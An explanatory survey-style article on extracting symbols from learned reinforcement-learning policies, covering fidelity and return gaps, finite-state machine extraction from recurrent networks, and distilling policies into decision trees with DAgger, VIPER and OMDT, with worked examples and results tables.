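# Extracting Symbols from Learned Agent Policies

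## What does it mean to find symbols in a neural policy, and why look for them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make sequences of decisions. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in each situation. The policy is usually a neural network, a large collection of unnamed numbers that training adjusts until the agent does well. Symbol extraction is the attempt to restate such a policy in discrete units that can be named, such as the branches of a decision tree or logical rules over statements like "the door is open". A planning program can search over these units, agents can send them to one another, and people can read them. Much of the difficulty is in determining whether the restatement is true of the network, since it may be useful in these ways without being accurate.

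### Agents, policies and a robot in a corridor

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes an agent that starts each time step in a state, which is a set of features of its situation. The agent chooses an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The return is the total reward over an episode. Researchers often discount it, so that rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ add up to r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃, with γ a little below 1. A policy gives one action for each state if it is deterministic, or a probability for each action if it is stochastic. Instead of learning from rewards, some agents learn a policy by imitating an expert's recorded choices.

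Suppose a robot works in a corridor of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, with a charger at cell 0. The two features of its state are its current cell x and its battery charge b, which ranges from 0 (empty) to 1 (full). It can keep working or turn back to the charger. It has learned a policy of turning back whenever b is below 0.1 + 0.05x, so the threshold is 0.2 at cell 2 and 0.5 at cell 8. A person who watches it for a while describes its behavior as "it returns when the battery is low" and, when asked what "low" means, says below 0.3.

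That summary is short, easy to follow, and matches the policy exactly at cell 4. But nearer the charger, the robot carries on at charges the person would call low, and farther out it turns back at charges the person would call fine. The summary leaves out position, so it misstates what the decision depends on even where it gets the action right. In a longer corridor, the robot following the same policy would turn back at cell 15 if its charge were below 0.85, but the summary's threshold would still be 0.3.

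Nobody can read a rule like "0.1 + 0.05x" off a real network. The rule is subsymbolic, meaning it is spread across many continuous numbers, none of which stands for a nameable category by itself. Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*. They evolved simulated animals that graze on a grid. The animals' networks came from mutation and survival, not reinforcement learning, but they are just as hard to read. Each animal has eleven inputs: the grass in four directions and underfoot, the presence of other animals in four directions, and its own energy and age. A network of 300 weights turns these into one of five actions, moving in one of the four directions or staying put.

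For one animal, the method returned a formula of five tokens: argmax(grass left, grass up, grass right, age). The animal goes left, up or right, whichever has the most grass, but goes down once its age (on a scale from 0 to 1) exceeds all three grass readings. The formula and the network chose different actions on three of 512 random inputs. The formula leaves out seven of the eleven inputs, including the animal's energy and the grass below it. A reader can therefore see an odd behavior that was invisible in the weights, which is that this animal goes down because it is old, whether or not there is anything to eat there.

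### Abstractions, fidelity and the return gap

A symbol is a discrete token that stands for a set of situations, so using symbols means deciding which differences between situations to ignore. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) formalizes this as a state abstraction, a function φ that maps each state s to an abstract state φ(s), which several states may share. If there are finitely many abstract states, they can serve as symbols. The person watching the robot uses a φ with two values, "low" for every state with b below 0.3 and "not low" for the rest. A symbol that is true or false of each state is called a predicate, and k predicates can distinguish at most 2ᵏ kinds of state. Abstraction A is finer than abstraction B if B merges every pair of states that A merges. Adding a predicate for "beyond cell 4" would make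 the person's abstraction finer.

An agent's task determines which differences between situations are worth representing with symbols. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) describes a hiker trying to get back to camp, who can manage with six abstract states, including stretches of wood, a bridge and the camp itself. These states leave out the clouds and the tilt of the hiker's head. Those details might matter for a different task, and the six states would then be useless. The useful way to group actions also depends on the task. For the hiker, "walk to the bridge" combines hundreds of muscle movements into one choice, which researchers call a skill or an option.

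Once someone has written a policy in symbols, the result is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original. Two numbers say how good the imitation is. The first is fidelity. *ReShap* (2026) defines it as the percentage of states in which the interpretable policy and the original output the same action. The definition is incomplete until someone says which states, and how often each one counts. For the corridor robot, the answer depends on how much of its time it spends far from the charger and with what charge. The near-perfect score of the grazing formula is for random inputs, not for the inputs that the animal met in its life, and on those it could be higher or lower. (The word also has another use. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure fidelity by removing the features or moments that an explanation marks as important and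 seeing how far performance falls. Scores of the two kinds are not comparable.)

The second number is the return gap: the policy's expected return minus the surrogate's. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, trained decision trees of at most 1,024 leaves on the choices of neural networks in standard simulated control tasks, then ran both. Some of their average returns:

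| Task | Network | Tree | Return gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer (a swimming body) | 355 | 355 | 0 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 500 | 488 | 12 |
| HalfCheetah (a running body) | 8,898 | 5,023 | 3,875 |
| Walker2d (a walking body) | 3,917 | 1,815 | 2,102 |
| LunarLander (landing a craft) | 149 | 233 | −84 |

Ringer and Tokic say the large losses were probably caused by the cap on leaves. They suggest that a simpler rule generalised better than the lunar-landing network because the network had overfitted.

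Fidelity limits the return gap, but only loosely. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a simple proof. If two policies start in the same situation and face the same chance events, their runs are identical as long as they choose the same actions, so the outcomes can differ only if the policies disagree at some step. The probability of that is at most the sum of the probabilities of disagreement at each step along the original policy's path. Multiplying this sum by the range of possible outcomes gives an upper bound on the return gap. With 1% disagreement per step, the gap is at most a fifth of the range in a 20-step episode, but at 100 steps the bound equals the whole range and rules nothing out. This is a worst case, and many disagreements are harmless, but it explains why 99% agreement is less reassuring in a long task than it sounds.

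A gap of zero also doesn't show that two policies act alike. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* that policies with equal returns may follow quite different strategies. Neither number is enough to establish faithfulness, which is how well a description captures how the policy decides, including in untested situations.

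### What planning, communication and explanation each need

Suppose the robot uses 0.05 of a full charge for each cell it travels. With a charge of 0.25, it can reach the charger from cell 2, which takes 0.1, but it runs out on the way from cell 9, which takes 0.45. Planning requires symbols that predict the results of actions, but the symbol "low" covers both states, so a planning program can't use it to predict whether the robot will reach the charger.

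Vereecken and colleagues give a minimal example of the same failure. From state 1, action *a* leads to state 2a and action *b* to state 2b. From 2a, action *a* leads to state 3, but from 2b it leads to state 4. If 2a and 2b are merged into a single symbol, the result of taking *a* from that symbol depends on the agent's previous action. The probability of reaching state 3 is 1 if that action was *a* and 0 if it was *b*. One can plan with a weighted average of the two cases, but the averaged model only approximates the real one.

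For communication, sender and receiver must instead connect the same token with the same situations and actions, but no person needs to understand it. Two corridor robots could coordinate perfectly using the signal "k7" if both had learned to use it the same way. If they used "low" but set different thresholds for it, they would mislead each other. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every animal the same inputs and the same formula language. The animals teach one another by sending formulas. The receiver runs the formula on 32,768 inputs and trains its own network on the outputs.

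In a small environment, this teaching appeared to lengthen the animals' lives when they also retrained on formulas distilled from their own networks. But the language there contained only one formula, "go where the grass is highest", so every teacher sent the same message whatever its network did. The benefit must have come from the rule the researchers had supplied, not from knowledge passed between animals. The effect disappeared in a larger environment with the full language.

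Symbols used to explain a policy have to make sense to people and also be true of the policy, and it is easy to get the first without the second. Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, grouped the camera images and joint positions from robot demonstrations into clusters and built a small state machine on top of them. A GPT language model then gave the clusters readable names, such as "Hold", based on representative examples of each. Such a name may well fit, but it is based on typical members of the cluster and may not describe the rest. In Veronese and colleagues' approach, people define the predicates first, and the method then looks for rules that use them. People understand these predicates from the start, but the policy may depend on something for which nobody supplied a predicate. Veronese and colleagues also complain that summaries built by clustering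 typically come with no formal check of how closely they reflect the agent's real decision process.

One set of symbols can sometimes serve all three purposes. For example, "has enough charge to get home with a tenth to spare" predicts whether the robot will reach the charger, could be defined for another robot, makes sense to a person and matches the policy exactly. It is a single predicate, about as short as "the battery is low", but someone has to think of it.

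### The case for a common language

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* that AI systems should provide symbols in human terms, regardless of how the systems work internally. They separate two reasons for wanting symbols that people often conflate. They take no side on whether a machine might reason better with symbols, but they think there is a compelling case that people need symbols to deal with the machine.

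The argument for symbols is that people will want to give agents explicit advice and hear reasons in return, and a vocabulary people already understand suits this better than the alternatives. People could learn to read the machine's internal representations, but the authors call this "a rather poor way for us to design *our* future". The two sides could also exchange raw data, such as videos, highlighted image regions or recordings of movements. This works for skills that are hard to put into words, but it demands too much of the human when a task has explicit rules. The agent can still make its decisions by other means, as long as it can build a parallel description of them in the shared vocabulary and take instructions in it.

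Symbols that a system invents for its own efficiency are therefore not automatically enough. Kambhampati and colleagues see "little reason to expect" that a pure learner's abstractions will match human ones, and they extend this warning to symbols learned for planning in other researchers' work. This is an expectation rather than a finding, and some abstractions could still overlap by chance. The paper also does not test its claim about mental load, which it supports mainly by noting that humans developed language and that even basketball players have coined terms for their moves.

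Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that building such an interface takes work. Someone has to collect the vocabulary and link each word to the agent's data, typically with a classifier trained on positive and negative examples. These classifiers make mistakes, and the vocabulary will have gaps. In one of their systems, a user asks why the agent chose its plan over the one the user expected. The system searches for an answer in the user's concepts, such as a precondition that the expected plan fails to meet. If it finds none, it concludes that a concept is missing. The corridor robot shows why that last step matters. If "low battery" is the only word available, every description of the policy will be wrong somewhere, so the system should ask for a new word. Kambhampati and colleagues add that when an agent outperforms people, the missing concept may be one that no human has yet, and the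 machine would have to teach it.

### Describing a policy or replacing it

A surrogate can describe a network that goes on making the decisions, or it can replace the network. A description should be judged by how faithfully it matches the network, regardless of its return, while a replacement should be judged by its return, and disagreement with the old network may even be welcome. The lunar-landing tree scored 84 points more than the network it came from, which makes it an attractive replacement but a suspect description, because a difference that large suggests that the tree acts differently in states that matter.

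A tree can easily shift from one role to the other. Ringer and Tokic go on to prune their trees, keeping each cut if the return, measured by running the smaller tree, stays above a threshold. This test doesn't compare the tree's actions with the network's, so each accepted cut can make the two differ more. The final tree may be a good controller that a person can read, but it would be a mistake to present it as an account of how the network decides.

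Training a policy in symbolic form from the start, instead of extracting symbols later, is appealing because a policy that is readable throughout has no faithfulness problem: the text is the policy. Saulières counts 54 works that do this and 34 that fit a surrogate to an opaque policy, half of them using decision trees. The first group is varied. Twenty of the 54 are hierarchical policies, in which a high-level policy chooses among learned skills, and only 12 of those 20 were designed with interpretability in mind.

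Many recent designs are only partly symbolic. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) uses symbolic reasoning to choose among skills and neural networks to carry them out, because there would be too many rules to read if they covered every low-level action. One can then inspect which skill the agent picks, but not how the skill works. Pan and colleagues' robots mix the two more closely. A state machine outputs a rough action and a neural network adds a correction. When the task branches, that correction steers the robot into one branch or the other, so the state machine's diagram shows the branches but not how the robot chooses between them.

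## How can a policy with memory be turned into a finite-state machine?

Some tasks need a policy with memory, because the same sensor readings can require different actions. Suppose the corridor robot must stay on its charger until the battery is full. When it is at the charger with half a charge, it should stay if it came to recharge, but carry on if it is passing through while working. Its position and charge are the same in both cases, so it has to remember what it was doing.

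A recurrent neural network stores this memory in a hidden state, a list of numbers it carries from one step to the next. At step t, the network turns its observation into features fₜ, combines them with the previous hidden state to get a new one, hₜ = δ(hₜ₋₁, fₜ), and then picks an action, aₜ = π(hₜ). The hidden state may hold dozens or hundreds of numbers, and nothing marks which of them record that the robot is recharging.

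A Moore machine does the same job with a finite number of states. Each state has one action attached to it, and a table gives the next state for every pair of current state and observation symbol. The robot needs only two. Picture two circles, labelled "work" and "recharge". An arrow marked "battery low" runs from "work" to "recharge", and an arrow marked "battery full" runs back. Any other reading loops back to the circle it started from. A half-full battery therefore leads to working from one circle and recharging from the other. (In a Mealy machine, a close relative, the action depends on the current observation as well as the state, so fewer states may do.)

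### Quantized bottleneck insertion

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, suspected that many networks use their continuous memory to keep track of a few discrete facts. Their method for exposing those facts, quantized bottleneck insertion, starts from a network that already performs well:

1. Run the policy and save the features and hidden states it produces. For Atari games, Koul and colleagues let the policy play normally for a random number of steps and then mixed in random actions, to make the data more varied.
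2. Train two autoencoders, one on the features and one on the hidden states. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from it. Here the middle layer rounds every unit of the code to −1, 0 or 1, so a code of B units has 3ᴮ possible values.
3. Insert the autoencoders into the policy network. From now on, the network's features and memory have to pass through the codes at every step.
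4. If the score has dropped, fine-tune the altered network until its action probabilities match the original's. Training it only to choose the same action was much less stable.
5. Run the altered network and tabulate what happens. Each distinct memory code becomes a state and each distinct feature code an observation symbol.
6. Minimise the machine by merging states. Two states can merge if they have the same action and every observation leads from them to states that can also merge. Observation symbols with identical effects merge too.

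The rounding in the second step has zero slope almost everywhere, which blocks the gradient needed for training, so Koul and colleagues compute the gradient as if the rounding were not there. The usual tanh function is steep at zero, which makes the value 0 hard to produce, so they replace it with 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x), which is flat at zero.

Training a network with discrete memory from the start would make this conversion unnecessary. Koul and colleagues could not get such networks to play Atari games well, although ordinary recurrent networks learned the games without trouble.

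### Tests with known answers

Koul and colleagues first tried the method on tasks whose smallest correct machine they already knew. In their Mode Counter environments, a hidden variable switches among four modes, and the agent must choose the action that matches the current mode. In the Amnesia version, each observation reveals the mode, so the agent needs no memory. In Blind, the observations are useless but the modes follow a fixed schedule, so the agent has to count steps. In Tracker, the observation is informative only when a new mode begins, so the agent has to use the observations and count steps.

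They ran each version with four combinations of code sizes. In 11 of the 12 runs, the minimised machine was exactly correct, with four states for Amnesia and ten each for Blind and Tracker. The Blind machine had a single observation symbol, which showed that the policy ignored its input. The remaining run, on Tracker with the smallest codes, was 98% accurate and had 50 states instead of ten.

The Tomita grammars are seven rules for accepting or rejecting strings of 0s and 1s. The fifth accepts strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, which takes four states to track. With a 16-unit code, the method recovered the known machine for six of the seven grammars. With an 8-unit code, the machine for the fifth grammar had 115 states instead of four and was 96% accurate. The sixth grammar requires a count modulo 3, which takes three states, but the network had learned it only to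 99% accuracy, and the extracted machines had 11 or 12 states. A small error in the network or the code can evidently add many states, so an unexpectedly large machine may be a sign of an error in one of them.

### Six Atari games

For Atari nobody knew what the machines should look like. The table gives one of the best-scoring runs for each game.

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before minimising | States after | Observation symbols after |
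|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 379 | 3 | 11 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 | 27 |

The machine for Pong shrank from about 380 states to three, one for each action, and still earned the full score of 21. Each observation symbol led to the same state regardless of the previous state, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy reacts to the screen and needs no memory. The machines for Freeway and Bowling have only one observation symbol, so they ignore the screen. The Freeway agent always moves up. The Bowling agent plays an opening sequence of actions and then repeats a loop, a pattern that is hard to notice by watching it play.

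The losses in Breakout and Space Invaders arose before the machines were minimised, and minimising them did not change the scores. Koul and colleagues traced the losses to rare situations that the autoencoders reconstructed badly. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. The machine did not press it, and the game timed out. An autoencoder is trained to keep its average error low, and a situation that occurs once in a long game barely affects that average. Such a machine could choose the same action as the network on nearly every step and still lose close to half the score.

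### What minimising hides

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) objected to the method's last step, minimisation, which preserves the machine's behaviour but can merge situations that a person would tell apart. For example, their minimised Ms. Pac-Man machine can be in the same state when the board is full early in the game, when the board is nearly empty at the end, or when a ghost is right beside the agent.

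Their figures for Pong suggest that minimising can even reverse the apparent logic of a policy. Before minimising, one of their machines had 383 states and 369 observation symbols, but the screen never affected the next state, so the machine followed a fixed script. The minimised version had three states and 12 symbols, and the next state depended on the screen in all three. A likely reason is that a table of 383 states by 369 symbols has over 141,000 cells, and one game fills in very few of them. The minimising algorithm was designed for tables with gaps, and it can fill each gap with whatever allows the most merging. Some of the transitions in the minimised machine may therefore come from the algorithm rather than from anything the network did.

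Danesh and colleagues start from the full machine instead and simplify only its diagram. They collapse each run of states without branches into one long arrow, unroll loops that the agent repeats a fixed number of times, and merge parallel arrows. This leaves the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. To see what drives a decision, they take two observations that lead down different branches and compute how much each pixel contributes to the difference.

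For one Pong machine, this left a single decision point, which the agent reached once per round before entering one of three loops. The network had learned to tell odd rounds from even ones by a tiny difference in where the ball starts. The frames on either side of the decision were almost identical. The pixels that mattered were around the ball and the tips of the paddles, so they could easily be misread as evidence that the agent was checking the ball's position to plan its shot.

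They then tested whether such branches matter, using a procedure they call functional pruning. It removes one branch at a time, starting with the least used, and sends the agent down the most used branch instead. If the score holds up, the removal is permanent. The table shows the results for the larger of the two code sizes they tried.

| Task | Decision points in the full machine | After pruning | Score of the full machine | After pruning |
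|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Bowling | 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Breakout | 5 | 0 | 404 | 404 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 34 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,080 |
| Seaquest | 18 | 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 35 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| CartPole | 7 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 79 | 2 | −77.1 | −79.9 |
| Lunar Lander | 249 | 230 | 204.9 | 197.3 |

All seven finite-state machines for Atari games could play just as well without input from the screen. Danesh and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the analysis on networks trained with R2D2, a stronger learning algorithm.

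### Scripts, branches and purposes

This is possible because the games were deterministic, so the same actions always produced the same frames. Replaying the recorded actions of a good game without seeing the screen therefore earns the same score. Determinism also explains how the Pong policy can look purely reactive in one diagram and purely scripted in another. If each frame appears at only one step, "move up at step 40" and "move up when the screen looks like this" produce the same game, and a recording is not enough to determine which rule the policy follows. Distinguishing them requires changing the screen and checking whether the action changes.

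Danesh and colleagues point out that a network doesn't have to learn a winning script just because one exists. Most of their networks did branch on what was on the screen, but to no benefit. They compare this to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes to a store according to whether the temperature is an even or odd number. A diagram of the driver's decisions should include the temperature because it does determine the route, but it would be wrong to infer that the driver has a reason to care about the weather.

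However, a pruned machine, like a pruned decision tree, replaces the policy and doesn't describe it. The original Pong network did respond to the ball, even though doing so served no purpose, and it might have behaved differently if someone had moved the ball.

The three control tasks at the bottom of the table start from random positions, so no fixed sequence of actions solves them, and the decision points that remained after pruning made sense. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart. Its pruned machine mostly alternates between pushing left and pushing right, and changes from left to right when the pole's velocity passes a clear threshold. In Acrobot, the agent has to swing a two-link arm up to a given height. Its pruned machine builds momentum by applying torque one way until the lower link can rise no further, then reversing the torque to add to the pull of gravity. The minimised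 Acrobot machine had only three states, but Danesh and colleagues could not work out from it what the agent was doing.

The approach did not produce a readable machine for Lunar Lander. Pruning removed only 19 of the machine's 249 decision points and left over 1,300 states. Danesh and colleagues could explain individual decisions, such as an early one that fires an engine to counter the craft's drift, but they could not concisely explain the whole machine. Atari games with added randomness were also difficult, because different episodes passed through mostly different states. Danesh and colleagues leave two explanations open. The codes may have been too fine, or the networks may store many near-scripts and follow whichever is closest to the current situation.

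### Learning a machine by questioning the network

Researchers began extracting machines from recurrent networks in the 1990s, using small networks that had learned to recognise formal languages. They divided the space of hidden states into a grid or into clusters and followed the network from one cell to the next. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, explain why this scales badly. Splitting each of 50 hidden numbers into two intervals gives 2⁵⁰ cells. When they tried this approach, they could not extract a complete machine in 1,000 seconds, and the partial ones often had more than 60,000 states.

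Their alternative uses L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns a machine by querying a teacher about whether a given string belongs to the language and whether a proposed machine is correct. If the machine is wrong, the teacher must supply a string on which it fails. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with the language of strings that have an even number of a's and an even number of b's. The strings "a" and "b" are both rejected, so L* first treats them as the same state. The resulting machine wrongly rejects "bb". L* then finds that adding an "a" separates the two strings, because the teacher accepts "aa" but rejects "ba". It splits the state and continues until it has all four states.

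Running a string through the trained network shows whether the network accepts it, but no direct test shows whether a proposed machine matches the network on every string. Weiss and colleagues therefore compare the machine with a coarse partition of the network's hidden states. When the two classify a string differently, the researchers run it through the network to see which is wrong. They give L* the string as a counterexample if the machine is wrong, or refine the partition if the partition is wrong. Every counterexample L* receives is therefore a string on which the machine and the network differ, but agreement between the machine and the partition does not guarantee that the machine matches the network. The method recovered each of the seven Tomita grammars in under two seconds.

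The counterexamples are useful even when extraction fails. One network trained to recognise simple email addresses made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. But the method never produced a machine that described the network well. The last one it proposed had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings.

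Koul and colleagues note that a machine produced by automata learning is a separate proxy for the network, whereas their own codes are part of the network and allow it to be fine-tuned. However, automata learning can work without access to the network's internal states. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026), for example, infers a probabilistic machine from an agent's recorded actions and observations.

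### Machines that can be checked

A finite machine can also be used to calculate the exact probability that the agent will, for example, reach its goal. In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) adapt quantized bottleneck insertion for tasks where the agent sees only part of its situation but engineers have a full model of the environment. They combine the extracted machine with that model and compute the probability with a program called a model checker. If the probability is too low, they use the checker to identify the critical situations. They then either give the machine more memory or retrain the network, depending on how random the machine's choices are in those situations.

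In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) identify three weaknesses in the three-valued codes. The number of possible states grows exponentially with the length of the code, the machine cannot change state at random, and ignoring the rounding during training biases the gradients. They instead train a separate network to imitate the policy. This network's memory holds one of a fixed number of states, and the user chooses that number. Three states were often enough. In one task with 314,000 situations, the original policy reached its goal with an estimated probability of 0.85, and a three-state machine reached it with a computed probability of 0.84.

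That machine would still be too large to read, because each of its three states needs an entry for each of the task's roughly 158,000 possible observations. A machine with a small memory has a readable diagram only if there are also few possible observations.

On harder problems, where one policy had to handle thousands of variants of a task, the gap in performance between the finite-state machines and the original networks was larger. In one case it grew as the network improved. When Hudák and colleagues gave the imitating network a continuous memory instead of a discrete one, it matched the original. The loss therefore came from reducing the memory to a few states, not from the imitation itself.

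For some tasks, extracted machines can be proved correct. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, trained recurrent controllers to do arithmetic on a grid by reading, writing and moving one cell at a time. The controllers learned from records of an expert program's actions, without access to its internal states. After training on 25 records of binary addition with numbers of at most three digits, a controller correctly added 5,000-digit numbers. Papazov and colleagues then extracted finite machines from such controllers and proved that the machines do exactly what the expert program does on inputs of any length. Extending these proofs to the networks themselves requires further assumptions about the networks' numerical stability, which the researchers support with experiments.

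### State machines for robots

ENAP (Emergent Neural Automaton Policy), Pan and colleagues' method for controlling robots with a state machine and a neural correction on top, learns a probabilistic Mealy machine by adapting L* to work without a teacher. The machine's input symbols are the clusters of camera images and joint positions. A recurrent network summarises the history of symbols and actions as a vector, and ENAP treats two histories as the same state if their vectors are similar enough. Instead of asking a teacher about a string, it looks up what happened in the recorded demonstrations after similar histories. Instead of asking about the whole machine, it traces test demonstrations through the machine and adds new states if no path fits one of them.

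On a simulated benchmark with five tasks in a row, ENAP started from the internal features of FLOWER, a large pretrained robot model, and completed the whole sequence 96.8% of the time, against 90.6% for FLOWER itself. It used 571 million parameters to FLOWER's 947 million. On a real robot stacking Lego bricks, ENAP succeeded 88% of the time, against 59% for a much larger model. In the Lego task, the machine had a loop at the alignment stage that nobody had programmed, and the robot used it to try again when the bricks did not line up.

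These scores measure the machine and the neural correction together, so they give little evidence of how well the machine itself describes the robot's behavior. Pan and colleagues also found that three different backbones, the networks that convert images into features, produced different machines for the same peg-insertion task. The similarity threshold determines how finely the method divides the task, and an intermediate value gave the best results. Pan and colleagues regard the search for a "good" abstraction as ill-posed in general and prefer whichever abstraction makes the robot perform best.

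That is a reasonable way to choose a controller, but a problem for anyone hoping to learn the structure of a task from the diagram. The Bowling results show the same problem. The minimised machines of Koul and colleagues had 24 or 33 states and a single observation symbol, while those of Danesh and colleagues had four or five states and at least 12 symbols, yet both sets scored 60.

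## How can a policy be copied into a decision tree or a program?

A policy that needs no memory can be copied into a decision tree or a short program, which maps each situation straight to an action without a state machine. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, such as "is the charge below 0.3?", and each path through it ends in a leaf that gives an action. The obvious way to build one is behaviour cloning, which means recording a network's choices and fitting a tree to the records. CART, the standard algorithm, keeps adding whichever test best separates the recorded actions. The resulting tree can match the records closely but still perform badly when it is used to choose actions.

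### Why copying recorded choices fails

Suppose a copy agrees with the original policy in 98% of steps. If its errors are independent, the chance that it matches the original for 100 steps in a row is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. A single different action may be harmless, but it can also take the agent somewhere the original never goes. The corridor robot's policy always turns back in time, so no recording shows the robot at cell 9 with a charge of 0.2. A copy that fails to turn back in time and reaches that state has no training examples for it, so its error rate there may be far higher than 2%.

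*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper limit on the extra cost caused by a copy's errors. Let ε be the copy's error rate in the situations that the original policy visits, and let each step have a cost between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the chance of any error is at most Tε, and errors can add at most T to the total cost, so the expected extra cost is at most T²ε. Doubling the length of the episode quadruples this limit.

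Errors can accumulate this fast. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. If the model is wrong 2% of the time when given the correct previous item, Kääriäinen's formula gives an average of about 38 errors in 100 items, rather than two, when it has to work from its own outputs.

### DAgger

The remedy is to train the copy on the situations it gets itself into. DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues propose, works as follows:

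1. Run the original policy, record each situation and the action chosen, and train a first copy on these records.
2. Run the copy. For every situation it reaches, record the action that the original would have chosen there.
3. Add these records to the earlier ones and train a new copy on all of them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then keep the copy that does best in a validation test.

The second step requires an original policy that can give an action for any situation. This is hard for a human expert, but a neural network can easily answer millions of queries.

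If the final copy has an error rate of ε in the situations it visits itself, its extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the original takes over immediately. If the original can recover from a slip within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. But u can be as large as T when one slip can ruin the rest of the episode, and the limit is then no better than for behaviour cloning. The result also depends on getting ε low, which may be impossible if the copy has to be a very small tree.

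In practice, DAgger tends to produce better copies than behaviour cloning. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, found this both in simple control tasks and with simulated robots.

### VIPER and the cost of a mistake

DAgger treats all disagreements alike, but some matter much more than others. If the corridor robot turns back at cell 2 with a charge of 0.9, it loses a little working time. If it takes another step outward from cell 8 with a charge of 0.48, it reaches cell 9 with 0.43 but needs 0.45 to get home.

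Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a version of DAgger called VIPER that concentrates on the situations where a mistake is expensive. It uses two quantities that many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate anyway. Q(s,a) is the return the original would get if it took action a in state s and then carried on as usual. V(s) is its return if it acts as usual from the start. Before training each tree, VIPER draws a new sample from the collected situations, in which each state's chance of selection is proportional to

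V(s) − minₐ Q(s,a).

A state's weight is the loss from taking the worst available action there. If all actions lead to similar returns, the weight is close to zero and the state rarely appears in the training data. If one of them ends the episode, the state appears often, so misclassifying it adds more to CART's training error.

The reason for this weight is that the return gap is exactly the sum of V(s) − Q(s,a) over the states that the copy visits, where a is the action the copy takes. Nobody knows in advance which mistakes a tree will make, so VIPER assumes the worst one in each state. (Some networks output only action probabilities and have no Q. For these, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability instead.)

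They also construct a task in which the copy with higher fidelity performs worse. The agent starts in the middle of a row of states. The best policy is to walk left and step down at one particular state to collect a large reward. Walking right to the end of the row earns slightly less. A copy that always goes left agrees with the best policy in every state on its path except one but earns nothing, while a copy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the full reward.

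The main test of VIPER was Atari Pong. The original network played from the screen image, while the tree received a few numbers computed from the image, such as the position and velocity of the ball. VIPER found a tree with 769 nodes that earned the perfect score of 21. Without VIPER's weights, the smallest tree to do so had 7,967 nodes. For a score of 20, the trees had 127 nodes with the weights and 3,459 without them. These results are the main support for VIPER, because the guarantee for DAgger assumes a kind of training algorithm that does not exist for decision trees.

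In a team of agents, one can train a tree for each agent while its teammates still use their networks, but the finished trees then have to work with one another. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) grows the trees for all the agents together, one level at a time. It leaves out training situations in which too few of the trees would choose the right action, because one agent's correct move may be worthless if its teammates choose wrongly. With trees at most six levels deep, teams trained this way coordinated better in three simulated tasks than teams whose trees were trained separately.

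### When a small tree should not imitate

When a tree is too small to copy the whole policy, imitation can make it leave out the wrong parts. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, show this with an agent that crosses a slippery 12-by-12 grid with holes in it. The best policy often passes through the right-hand part of the grid, so VIPER used some of its tree's eight leaves for that region. But the tree was too simple to guide the agent there, so the agent stayed on the left, where the tree had too few leaves to avoid the holes.

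Their alternative, OMDT, does not use the original policy and instead searches for the small tree with the highest return. They write the task as an optimisation problem whose variables are how often the agent takes each action in each state. A solver maximises the total reward while keeping the frequencies consistent with how the environment behaves and the actions consistent with a tree of the given size. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1, OMDT scored 0.68 on the slippery grid and VIPER scored 0.19.

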